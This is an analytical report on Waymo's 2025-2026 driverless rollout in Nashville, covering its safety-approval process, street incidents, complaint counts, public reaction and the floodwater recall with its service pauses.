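Transport Topics, in a report that drew on an interview with Waymo's Nicole Gavel, dated the start of testing to March 2025. Engadget's *Waymo's vehicles are now fully driverless in Nashville* dates it to September 2025, when Waymo announced its partnership with Lyft. March is the better date, because 102.9 The Buzz, a local radio station relaying the broadcaster WKRN, reported that the cars had been mapping and learning the city "over the past year" when the safety drivers left. A September start would have given them only five months.

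The confusion may come partly from the word "testing", which can refer to both the mapping drives with a human at the controls and the later drives with the automated driving system (ADS) in control. None of these reports gives the date Waymo moved from one to the other in Nashville.

Nashville's streets have some unusual features for the software to handle. The Buzz's list of local hazards included tourists, aggressive merging on I-40 and pedal taverns, which are mobile bars that customers pedal.

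At least some cars still had a person aboard shortly before the February announcement. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a crash report that Waymo filed with federal regulators in January. A Waymo I-PACE with a test driver inside was stopped at an intersection when it and an SUV collided at 8:37 p.m. in clear weather. The SUV's airbags deployed, but nobody reported an injury. The report doesn't assign fault, though a stationary car is unlikely to have caused the crash.

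### The announcement of 9 February 2026

Waymo said on Monday 9 February that it had gone "fully autonomous in Nashville", according to a Reuters story in The Star. TechCrunch's *Waymo is testing driverless robotaxis in Nashville* reported that the company had removed the safety driver from its test vehicles. The cars were the same electric Jaguar I-PACEs, EVMagz reported. Waymo had promised in September to remove the drivers "in the coming months", and did so just under five months later.

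Nobody outside Waymo could book one of these cars. In *Waymo 100% Driverless in Nashville*, Shahan called the step "fully driverless testing" and wrote that the public service would come later in the year. Engadget reported that Waymo had not yet given a date for the first bookings.

Waymo welcomed its first public riders in Nashville on 7 April, and Lyft's customers could not get a car until September. If Waymo followed its usual order, its own employees were the only passengers before April. Other outlets wrongly described public service as already under way. *Waymo begins fully autonomous robotaxi service in Nashville* (Wang, 2026) also described the collaboration with Lyft as already active there, and Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Waymo had "officially launched" driverless ride-hailing on 9 February.

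### The money and the million-ride target

A week before the Nashville announcement, Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, nearly three times its valuation less than two years earlier. New investors Sequoia Capital, DST Global and Dragoneer led the round, according to *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Waymo did not disclose how much its parent company, Alphabet, contributed, but Bloomberg reported $13 billion, about four-fifths of the total. The round was therefore weaker evidence of outside enthusiasm than its size suggests.

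Nashville was part of a wider expansion. Waymo planned to expand testing or open new services in 20 cities during 2026. It began taking riders from its interest list in Houston that February, according to Waymo (2026), and had just named Boston and Sacramento as cities it would enter within the year. *Waymo Starts Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Nashville* (Panzer, 2026) also lists Chicago and Charlotte among that month's announcements.

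Two days after the Nashville announcement, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company would pass one million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of 2026. It was then providing about 400,000 a week across six cities.

Waymo will almost certainly miss that target. It reported 500,000 weekly rides in late March, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch, and Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its July or October results calls. On 17 November a Waymo spokesperson put the number at "over half a million trips each week". Rides would have to grow by about 12 per cent a week from then to reach a million by New Year's Eve. They grew by about 3 per cent a week between early February and late March.

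"Over half a million" is a minimum, and the true figure could be much higher. FutureSearch points out that Waymo's weekly driverless miles rose by about 50 per cent between the second quarter and late November. But miles are a poor guide to rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state data to show that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. California had about 357,000 rides a week in September, only 8 per cent above its April peak. If the national total was then about 500,000, cities outside California, including Nashville, shared the remaining 143,000.

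Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a reported goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. At 500,000 rides a week, each of the 4,000 cars averages 125. Doubling the fleet would therefore produce about a million rides a week, but only if all the new cars were in service by December and as busy as the old ones.

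Waymo also paused all freeway driving in November after a ban in California, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The pause affected five of its 13 operating areas, but not Nashville, because Waymo had not opened freeway service there.

### How Waymo decides that a city is ready

Waymo itself decides when to remove its safety drivers, and its target gives it an interest in deciding quickly. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo staff, describes how the company makes the decision. The standard in the title means that the risk remaining after all precautions is acceptably low, not zero.

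According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies twelve criteria before it enters a new area, introduces a new vehicle or releases software that affects safety:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement |
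| Collision avoidance testing | How the ADS responds when other road users create a danger |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often cars stop improperly, slow down or get stranded |
| Rules of the road | Whether the ADS obeys the traffic rules that apply |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
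| High severity assessment | Situations with a high potential for injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known software bug |
| Risk management | Risks that missing or weak requirements leave open, and the time taken to resolve them |
| Field safety | New hazards that appear once the cars are in service |

Failing one item does not automatically stop a release. For example, if the ADS has not passed the test for a requirement, Waymo assesses the risk and tracks it if it is above "very low". The company combines the twelve results by judgement rather than a formula, and no criterion formally outranks the others. A single event can still block a deployment, and Favarò and colleagues write that this has happened.

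**Simulation.** Waymo does much of its collision avoidance testing in simulation. In one scenario Waymo (2022) described, a cyclist comes out from behind a parked truck. Waymo builds these scenarios from real traffic, entirely from synthetic data, or from test tracks, where it uses mannequins for some of the more dangerous ones. It can run a new version of the software through thousands of scenarios within hours.

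The benchmark is a model of a human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The model driver is sober and already looking at the danger, which makes it a harder standard than the average motorist. Waymo grades scenarios in groups. If, in a group of 100, the ADS avoids six crashes that the model driver has, but has two that the model driver avoids, the ADS scores better on the group as a whole. A good group score can therefore hide a specific weakness, which is one reason to examine the most dangerous situations separately.

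A simulation can also test only situations that somebody has recorded or imagined. Waymo tries to estimate what is missing by tracking how often it discovers new kinds of high-injury scenario. If it keeps finding them at a steady rate, its collection of scenarios is far from complete.

Eleven months of supervised driving in Nashville could reveal problems with a junction or a road marking, but it could not establish a serious crash rate, because such crashes are too rare for a test fleet to measure directly. If one happened every 5 million miles, 20 test cars each driving 150 miles a day would need more than four years to cover that distance once.

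Waymo therefore predicts the rate from actual collisions and simulated versions of near-collisions, using data from testing and earlier service. For example, if a safety driver brakes to avoid a van, a simulation can estimate what would have happened without the braking. The prediction for Nashville would have relied heavily on miles driven in other cities, so its accuracy would have depended on how closely Nashville's streets resembled theirs.

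The review considers where the cars will run and how many there will be. Waymo has to identify the road rules that apply there and turn them into testable requirements. It can also exclude conditions that the ADS handles less well, such as denser fog, and release new software to a few cars at a time.

It also sets a maximum mileage for the whole fleet and divides it among cities. Favarò and colleagues give the example of rain. The software may be approved for a certain range of rainfall, but two cities within that range can have different weather and pose different risks. The fleet is therefore judged ready only for a certain amount of driving. Limiting mileage reduces the number of crashes but doesn't make any single trip safer. If Waymo expected one injury crash per million miles, a fleet driving 50,000 miles a week would have one about every 20 weeks, while a fleet driving 500,000 would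 have one about every two weeks.

Each method has an owner inside Waymo who writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the final decision, including how many miles to allow in each city. It also approves the targets the software must meet. Waymo sets or reconfirms these targets before each evaluation begins, which should make it harder to lower one after a disappointing result.

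### What outsiders can check

Favarò and colleagues published the criteria without targets or numerical benchmarks, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. That is a reasonable argument against imposing one number on every company, but a weaker reason for Waymo to withhold its own numbers, since publishing them would help that discussion.

Waymo also maintains a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough to run without a human driver. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains the approach. A separate team inside the company writes the safety case, so that people are less likely to simply confirm their own work. CleanTechnica (2025) reported on an outside audit of Waymo's safety case and remote assistance programmes. Such an audit can show that the company's procedure is sound,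 but this one came three months before Waymo stopped using safety drivers in Nashville, so it could not cover the final decision there.

Federal crash reports, including the one on the January collision, are public. Waymo also publishes its own comparison with human drivers, but it left out Atlanta because it had driven too few miles there, and it had driven far fewer in Nashville.

California publishes much more information. Hubbard's figures come from the state's utilities commission, which publishes Waymo's rides, empty miles and collisions. They also include 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 in which remote staff helped a car, about four for every 100 rides. Waymo had told Senator Markey that how often its cars request help was a trade secret. The California figure may not measure exactly what Markey wanted, but it comes close. Tennessee law requires no such report, so Nashville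 has no equivalent data.

The best public test of Waymo's approval process is how its cars perform afterwards, and that record is mixed. Engadget noted that after the recalls over a utility pole and over chains and gates, Waymo had to issue another because its cars failed to stop for school buses. Federal investigators had opened an inquiry into the school bus incidents in Austin two weeks before the Nashville announcement. Mawakana said a software release had "already addressed this situation", but added that it was not a total fix because every encounter with a bus is different. The approved software had missed a well-known and predictable hazard, but Waymo found a correction and could send it to every car, which nobody can do with human drivers.

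### The test driver and the construction site

An anonymous test driver told the local broadcaster WSMV about near-collisions and erratic behaviour by the software on Nashville's streets. Nashville Scene reported that the driver quit because of the experience. Its article did not include a response from Waymo.

The driver's story is plausible. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reported that hard braking had injured test drivers at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. But near-collisions during supervised testing do not by themselves show that the cars were unsafe in February. Waymo employs safety drivers to catch such mistakes, and it may have corrected these before it removed the drivers. The account also doesn't include a rate, and five near-collisions would be alarming in 500 miles but might not be in 50,000. Waymo has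 records that could show how often the mistakes happened and whether it corrected them.

The other warning came in March, after the safety drivers had left. OECD's *Tesla and Waymo Robotaxis Involved in Multiple Crashes and Disruptions*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, records that Waymo's driverless cars disrupted a construction site in Nashville. The entry is weak evidence because an AI system wrote its summary, which has only one sentence on Nashville and does not describe the disruption or include a response from Waymo. Nashville Scene provides some support, as it reported in the spring that the cars had become stuck in construction sites. In that article, Waymo responded about driving conditions in general, saying that it follows local guidance and its own safety policies.

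A construction site is difficult for a car that relies on a detailed map, because cones and workers can change the layout overnight. Stopping there may avoid a worse mistake, but the car can still block nearby workers. Waymo's criterion on impeded progress covers such failures by setting target rates for improper stops and strandings, so a few need not count against a release.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let its cars drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this risk to the automated driving system either failing to recognise the zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. This fault does not account for what happened in Nashville in March, since the service there did not use freeways.

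## The first public riders and trouble on the streets, April and May 2026

Waymo let its first public riders into its Nashville cars on Tuesday 7 April 2026. That Friday night, a police officer had to drive one of the cars out of a downtown crosswalk, and videos of others blocking streets soon spread online. Most of the trouble involved cars that stopped, turned or waited in the wrong place. As of mid-May, NewsChannel 5 reported no serious injuries or major crashes involving the cars.

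### Who could ride, and where

Riders had to download Waymo's app and wait for an invitation. Waymo told people to watch its social media accounts for codes to skip the queue. In opening week, Pointer and Hauser's *Waymo officially launches its first self-driving car rides across Nashville* reported that thousands had signed up, while The Daily Wire's *Is Anyone Safe In A Car With No Driver?* put the waiting list at "tens of thousands". By 25 June, Waymo had welcomed tens of thousands of riders from the list.

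The service area covered about 60 square miles, including Downtown, Midtown, Music Row, Germantown, North Nashville, South Nashville, 12 South, East Nashville and Inglewood. The cars stayed off the interstates. Waymo was still testing at the airport, so visitors could not yet take one of its cars from there to a hotel.

Waymo gave no exact fleet size but indicated that it would start with "around a couple dozen" cars, according to AutoKaam's *52 Complaints, No Control*. With 24 cars, there would be at most one available car for every two and a half square miles. AutoKaam is a weak source, because it summarises a local news article, probably the Nashville Banner's, and wrongly treats Phoenix as a market Waymo has yet to enter. But a small fleet fits with Mayor Freddie O'Connell's remark in May that Nashville had seen problems even though only "a few cars" were on its roads.

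Reports of the fares differ. AutoKaam reported that passengers paid about twice the price of conventional ride-hailing. The Daily Wire described a difference of "just a few bucks", but it was writing about Waymo's rates in general. For a trip that costs $12 with a human driver, the first account implies a fare of about $24 and the second perhaps $15. Ride-hailing prices change with demand, and neither outlet compared prices for the same Nashville trip at the same time.

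The car arrives locked and opens only for the person who booked it. It carries up to four riders, who can press one button to make it pull over and another to speak to staff.

### The car in the crosswalk on Broadway

The best-documented incident happened at about 9 p.m. on Friday 10 April. Vince (2026) described it in *Watch Tenn. Police Officer Move Self‑Driving Waymo Vehicle Blocking Traffic*, drawing on reporting by the broadcaster WKRN. Police found a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a crosswalk, with crowds walking past it. Once a window came down, an officer got in and spoke to a Waymo representative, who verified the officer's identity. The officer then drove the car out of the intersection.

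Hoodline's *Officer Drives Waymo After Robot Taxi Blocks Broadway in Nashville* (2026) places the car near Broadway and 4th Avenue North. Hoodline wrote the article with AI assistance and seems to have confused some details. It attributes the police body-camera footage to Stephanie Bartenope, who said the car "didn't know what to do" and sounds more like a bystander. The location is still plausible, and AutoKaam also mentions a car stuck in a crowd near Lower Broadway. BroBible's *Waymo Wreaks Havoc On Nashville As Driverless Vehicles Turn Into Oncoming Traffic* (2026) adds that police moved a car to a nearby parking lot that weekend so it could resume driving itself later. All three reports probably describe the same car.

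The crowd most likely caused the difficulty. A car that waits for a clear path on Broadway may not get one on a Friday night because people keep stepping into the road, whereas a human driver can edge forward, catch someone's eye and take a small gap.

Hoodline reported Waymo's general explanation that such pauses are part of putting safety first. That is a good reason for the car to stop when people are in front of it, but a less convincing reason to stay in a crosswalk, where it forces pedestrians to walk around it and keeps other traffic waiting. Waymo also had some warning of the problem, since Vince reports that an officer had to move another Waymo that was blocking an intersection in March, before the public could ride.

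### Closed streets and roadworks

BroBible collected several residents' videos from the first week, most of them filmed around Lower Broadway:

| Place | What the car did | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The Gulch, near downtown | Had trouble at roadworks while workers tried to point it the right way | Roadworks |
| Outside the Ryman Auditorium | Turned left onto a one-way street that was closed at the time, with a passenger inside | Temporary closure |
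| Near the same street | Drove past the one-way street, then made a long U-turn that held up traffic | Possibly the same closure |
| Not given | Made a U-turn into oncoming traffic | Unclear |

The article does not explain how these incidents ended, and it includes no response from Waymo. Its tone is sensational and it understates Waymo's weekly rides by a factor of ten, so the videos are better evidence than the commentary. The videos show what can go wrong but not how often, because people rarely post clips of ordinary driving.

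Closures that the city had planned well ahead seem to have been easier for the cars. When Nashville Scene's editor used the app on the day of the city's marathon in late April, it warned that road closures had made some routes and pickup points unavailable, so Waymo had evidently entered the marathon closures into its system. But when police or a road crew close a street at short notice, the car has to recognise the change on the spot from cones, barriers or a worker's hand signals. The turn outside the Ryman suggests that at least one car failed to recognise such a change. Hoodline also cites reports by the broadcaster WSMV of cars attempting restricted turns and creeping around street crews.

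The Scene mentioned cars stuck in 12South as well, but gave no cause and joked that it "could happen to anyone".

### The school bus report

AutoKaam reported in April that a Waymo "appeared to ignore a school bus and proceed through a crosswalk". The report gave no date, place or explanation from Waymo. It also left out details needed to judge how serious this was, such as whether the bus had its stop sign out and whether anyone was crossing.

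If the report is accurate, it is more worrying than the overcautious car on Broadway, because this car would have kept moving where children might be. The failure would also have little to do with Nashville's crowds or roadworks, since stopping for a school bus is a fixed rule. Federal investigators were already examining how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses in Austin, which makes the claim easier to believe. But knowing about a problem elsewhere can also make witnesses quicker to see it at home, and one second-hand sentence is not enough to establish that it happened in Nashville.

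### The train crossing

In May, several Waymos waiting in traffic at a train crossing became "confused", according to NewsChannel 5. A couple of them left the queue and got in the way of oncoming traffic. The broadcaster did not name the crossing, give the exact date or explain how the cars got clear.

The cars in this incident may have mistaken a queue for an obstruction. Pulling out is a sensible way to pass a parked delivery truck, but if the vehicle ahead is waiting for a train, it puts the car in the oncoming lane with nowhere to go. Waymo's statement to NewsChannel 5 did not explain the incident, so this is only a guess, but neither a crowd nor roadworks was the cause.

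It matters that more than one car was involved. Waymos run the same software, so two of them in the same spot may well make the same mistake, whereas one impatient human driver in a queue doesn't usually make the next one pull out.

### A collision with a reversing pickup

Waymo also reported a collision in Nashville that April to federal regulators. According to Waymo's report, a copy of which is on Platform Aeronaut, a driverless Waymo was stopped behind a pickup truck in a queue at a red light at 2:01 a.m. when the pickup reversed into it. The Waymo was damaged, but nobody reported an injury.

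### What the complaint counts can show

Residents can report problems on the hubNashville website or by calling 311, according to *Waymo Cars Back On The Road And Accepting Passengers* (Byrom, 2026), from the local radio station Mix 92.9. WKRN reported about 33 complaints "in the past month", according to a Hoodline article of 20 April. Later in April, Nashville Scene cited a Nashville Banner count of more than 50 since 7 April, which AutoKaam gives as 52.

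WKRN's month began before the public could ride, while the Scene counted from opening day, so the difference of 19 between their totals doesn't show how many new complaints residents made in between. If ten of WKRN's 33 complaints came before 7 April, for example, only 23 came from opening day onward, and the increase was 29. Byrom's article at the end of June gave no newer total.

The number of complaints can also differ from the number of incidents. Five people stuck behind one Waymo on Broadway could file five complaints, while a car that passes a school bus on a quiet street might produce one or none. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page, staff do not validate the reports they receive, and the city's log omits incidents that people only post on social media. The same is probably true of hubNashville, which also relies on residents to report incidents.

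Some of the increase in complaints may also have come from publicity, as more people learned where to file them. The day after the opening, Axios' *Waymo launches autonomous car rides in Nashville* (2026) reported a new hubNashville section for driverless cars, although the city had created a place for such complaints by late 2025.

AutoKaam argues that 52 complaints in under three weeks suggest a rate "far higher" than for human-driven ride-hailing. It may be right, but it offers no figure for human drivers. Twenty-four cars over 19 days would give about one complaint for every nine days that a car was in service. Comparing that with Lyft's drivers would require knowing how often residents complain about them. People also have less reason to report a Lyft driver who blocks a lane, because it isn't a novelty and they may not know the car is working for Lyft.

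The complaints are more useful for finding places where the cars have trouble. Ten independent reports about one junction would be worth acting on even if nobody knew the citywide rate. WKRN's count included several complaints from downtown, and officials hoped the reports would help them identify problem blocks and improve training for police and firefighters.

### How police and firefighters deal with an empty car

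A police officer who needs a Waymo moved usually has to contact the company first, through a toll-free hotline or a QR code on the car's side windows. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo's operations staff can then confirm that the car will not move and explain how to disengage the system, cut the power or drive the car manually. After taking control, the officer can drive the Jaguar like any other car.

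The Broadway incident followed this pattern, with an identity check added. The check keeps traffic waiting longer, but without it anyone who climbed in and claimed to be a police officer might drive off in the car.

Firefighters face different dangers. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) covers the Jaguar I-PACE and includes material from the carmaker's own instructions for first responders. It has sections on:

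- disconnecting the 12-volt battery and the high-voltage battery
- stopping the car from rolling away
- "Do Not Cut" zones, where rescuers should keep their cutting tools away from the bodywork
- airbags and other restraints
- fires, and cars that are partly or fully under water.

Most of these hazards would exist in any electric Jaguar. But after a crash, a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to switch it off or tell firefighters how many people were inside, and a passenger may not know how the car works.

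Metro police leaders saw the cars up close in early February, according to WLAC's *Waymo Prepares to Bring Autonomous Vehicles to Nashville* (2026). Police told WKRN that officers had received training. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person at over 150 agencies, but that total does not show how many work in Nashville. It also offers a free three-part course on how the cars respond to emergency scenes, how to approach the cars, and how to free passengers or disconnect a battery.

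The lawyer Michael McCready advised ordinary road users to treat a crash with a Waymo like any other. He told Pointer of NewsChannel 5 that people should call the police if anyone is injured and notify Waymo through its app.

These procedures work, but they need a person on the street. When an officer has to move a car, it takes time away from other work, and officers downtown are busy on Friday nights. State law also forbids the city from keeping the cars off Broadway.

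### What people in Nashville thought

Governor Bill Lee praised the opening in Waymo's announcement, crediting the private sector with "expanding mobility in ways we couldn't achieve on our own". Nashville's leaders, who had no say in the decision, were less enthusiastic. According to AutoKaam, the mayor's office would not comment directly in April and pointed to the state law. By mid-May, O'Connell was speaking publicly about "difficult scenarios" after "just a few weeks".

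Vice Mayor Angie Henderson was more even-handed. "We have messy, busy streets with traffic and a whole lot of users," she told NewsChannel 5, adding that these streets can challenge any vehicle, with or without a human driver. Her point is fair to Waymo, but it also means the company could not treat the problems downtown as unusual. Elsewhere in Tennessee, Chattanooga Mayor Tim Kelly had asked Waymo to come to his city too, Nashville Scene reported in 2025.

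Waymo answered criticism by pointing to human drivers. In a statement to NewsChannel 5, the company called the status quo "unacceptable" and cited more than 30 traffic deaths in Nashville so far that year, including those of 13 pedestrians. Those deaths are a strong argument for safer streets, but they don't show that a couple of dozen Waymos had made the city safer, or justify a Waymo blocking a crosswalk.

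Grace Sutherland Smith, executive director of AgeWell Middle Tennessee, said that booking a car in advance could save people from taking time off work to drive relatives to appointments. Waymo works with AgeWell and the National Federation of the Blind in Nashville, and it published Smith's statement in its own announcement, so her statement was not an independent assessment. The service helps people who can no longer drive but can walk to the kerb, though anyone who needs help walking would still need a companion.

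Transit advocates worried about jobs and traffic. Manaen Hall, a transit advocate whom Metro appointed to its Transportation Licensing Commission, named the loss of driving work as the main concern, according to AutoKaam. Waymo acknowledged "changes to certain jobs" and pointed to new work in maintenance and dispatch. Nashville Scene argued that even if the cars drive perfectly, forty people in ten robotaxis take up far more road than forty people on a bus.

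Witherite Law argued in *Why is Waymo using Nashville as a test case for robotaxis* that "when convenience gets ahead of caution, the public pays the price". The firm represents people injured in crashes, so it has both experience and a financial interest. The specific failures it listed happened in San Antonio, Austin and Los Angeles, not in Nashville.

Riders were often happier with the cars than people who only shared the road with them. The Daily Wire's writer, who rode with a Waymo spokesperson, loved the trip and described the car calmly avoiding a jaywalker and a man pushing a grocery cart into the street. The Scene's editor, who rode without a host, found the empty driver's seat "plain creepy" and felt nervous among downtown's pedestrians and party vehicles, but relaxed on quieter streets. One resident wrote to Crofton, the Scene's humorous advice columnist, that they had to resist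 an urge to run the cars off the road.

Surveys offer only a rough check on these anecdotes. The Scene cited a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which 13 per cent of respondents trusted autonomous vehicles. The Tennessean's readers were evenly split in an informal poll, but respondents chose to take part, so the result may not reflect opinion across Nashville.

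## The flood recall, the pause and the opening to everyone, May and June 2026

In late May 2026, Waymo stopped carrying passengers in Nashville because of flooding in other cities. There are no reports of its Nashville cars being in floodwater. The problem with floodwater had started a month earlier in Texas and led to a recall of every driverless Waymo. Waymo later resumed rides in Nashville and dropped the waiting list on 25 June, although it had not announced a permanent fix.

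### From San Antonio to Nashville

On 20 April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into Salado Creek. Waymo suspended rides in the city, and by mid-May its cars were driving there again without customers, TTNews (2026) reported.

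On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. Another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded street and got stuck. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that crews had to recover only that car, and that the storm "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. Waymo then paused its Atlanta service too.

News reports give different numbers of paused cities because Waymo kept adding to the list. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026), an early version of a Bloomberg story, lists Atlanta as the second city. A later version, TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, adds Austin, Dallas and Houston as of 21 May. By 22 May, Waymo had also paused service in Nashville, the sixth city. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, a story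 from the news agency UPI dated 27 May, lists all six.

### What the recall changed

In a software recall, a company formally reports a safety defect to NHTSA and corrects it by changing the software, usually without taking the car to a garage. Waymo owned all the affected vehicles, so it had no customers to notify.

The recall covered 3,791 automated driving systems, including every one that Waymo used for driverless operation, and therefore those in the Nashville cars. Waymo limited its description of the defect to "higher speed roadways", where a car might slow but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross.

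Waymo restricted the cars on the day of the San Antonio incident, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall filing is dated 6 May, and NHTSA acknowledged it on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

The restrictions were an interim remedy that used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. For example, a Waymo could use a 40 mph road that dips under a railway bridge on a dry day, but would be sent another way when heavy rain was likely. The restrictions did not change how a car reacts to water in front of it, so they worked only if Waymo recognised the risk before the car got there. Waymo wrote that it was still developing the final remedy.

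### Why standing water is hard to judge

The San Antonio car had detected the water, but it also had to judge whether it could get through. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxis Have To Take A Break In Atlanta* (2026) raised the question of how a robotaxi can tell how flooded a road is. A camera captures the surface of the water, and a lidar pulse may not reach the road underneath, so water 10 centimetres deep can look much like water 60 centimetres deep. The map shows the road as it was before the rain, and UPI pointed out that shallow-looking water can hide stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement or a fast current.

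Human drivers misjudge floods too. The same Atlanta storm submerged several vehicles on the Downtown Connector, a freeway through the city, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. But a person can watch whether the car ahead makes it through, and can usually remember which underpasses flood.

A robotaxi can also be too careful and block streets in heavy rain by stopping at every large puddle. WSB-TV (2026) reported both problems in Atlanta, where some Waymos got stuck in the water and others stopped because they could not gauge its depth.

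### What went wrong in Atlanta

Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to help decide where its cars should run. On 20 May, the car reached the flooded street before the agency had issued a flash flood alert. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that these alerts are "just one of the inputs" in its weather monitoring, but the other inputs didn't keep the car out of the water either.

A more basic limit of alerts is that they may miss floods that are very local or not caused by a storm. FOX 5 Atlanta reported that debris had clogged storm drains near the Connector, and a blocked drain can flood one road while the next stays passable. The Atlanta newspaper also asked how a Waymo would respond to flooding from a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer. There would be no storm to forecast, so the car would have to recognise the danger by itself.

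One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in a different Waymo that afternoon. A commute that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times:

1. It tried to pull over for safety but chose a flooded church parking lot. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
2. About 15 minutes later, near Morehouse College, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It stopped for five to ten minutes before getting out on its own.
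3. Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while cars in the left-hand lane were getting through. An agent reversed it out again.

The app estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes. After Knudsen spoke to customer service, an Uber with a human driver arrived in about 20 minutes.

Knudsen's ride suggests that the recall described only part of the problem. The restrictions applied to higher-speed roads, so they would not have covered a church parking lot. Unlike the San Antonio car, Knudsen's apparently did not slow down on the second occasion, which suggests that it failed to recognise the water at all.

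Knudsen's description of an agent "manually" reversing the car is also hard to reconcile with Waymo's statement, in a letter to Senator Markey, that remote staff cannot steer its cars. The agent may have suggested a path backwards that the automated driving system followed, which would look much the same to a passenger.

### The pause and return in Nashville

Waymo's pause in Nashville seems to have been a precaution. UPI attributed the six-city suspension to earlier incidents and to forecasts of more heavy rain in the South. The incidents it described were in San Antonio and Atlanta. There is no evidence that a car stalled in Nashville, though a brief stall that nobody filmed could have gone unnoticed.

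Rides in Nashville had probably resumed by the end of May, after a pause of about a week, but the exact date is unclear. Atlanta's service resumed on Wednesday 27 May, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) cited a Waymo statement to CBS News Atlanta that rides had resumed in every paused city. WSB-TV instead reported that each city would resume according to its own conditions.

A local post from 29 June is weak evidence that the cars were away for longer, for most of June. In it, Byrom wrote "They're baaack" and told listeners they would start noticing more of the cars again. But the post was about the opening to everyone four days earlier, and it gave no date for the cars' return.

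The cars returned to service under fleetwide limits. Waymo said they could drive in heavy rain but that it might pause them when rain was intense or flash flooding was possible. It was also limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur. It did not name any Nashville streets or give a rainfall threshold, and it told riders to check the app for the latest status.

### The opening on 25 June

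On Thursday 25 June, Waymo (2026) announced that anyone in Nashville could download its app and book a ride. The service area was no larger than in April, and Waymo was still testing at the airport. Waymo did not mention the recall or the pause there, but said its preparation allowed it to "safely navigate fast-changing weather".

Waymo said it had welcomed "tens of thousands of riders" from its interest list since April, which is plausible even for a small fleet. If 20,000 people each took one trip alone over about 72 days of service, excluding a week for the pause, the original couple of dozen cars would have averaged roughly 12 trips a day each. Waymo's national figures for the autumn work out at about 18 trips per car per day. A total of 90,000 riders would have required more than 50, so either the true number was near the bottom of the range or the fleet had grown. The figure counts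 riders rather than trips, so it does not show how many people rode more than once.

### The missing remedy and the San Francisco storms

In its May letter, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended recall report. Waymo does not appear to have filed one by early December. It has updated other recall reports quickly; NHTSA has a 2 July version of the June filing on freeway construction zones, for example. Waymo may have improved how its cars handle water without calling the work finished, since it said in May that more software updates were coming. As far as the public filings show, the flood recall still relies on the interim limits.

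Flooding in San Francisco tested those limits on 18 November. Waymo had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in The Machine Record, an online register of incidents. But a Waymo stopped in front of the flood on Oak Street, where water was spouting from manholes, and blocked one of the few passable lanes, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. The register lists another Waymo as disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, described traffic jams around several of the cars. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m.

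The car in San Antonio had driven into deep water, while the one on Oak Street made the opposite mistake, stopping and blocking the drivers behind it. Stopping is much safer and may mean that the software had improved, though one car is little evidence. The car still could not distinguish a flooded lane from a passable one.

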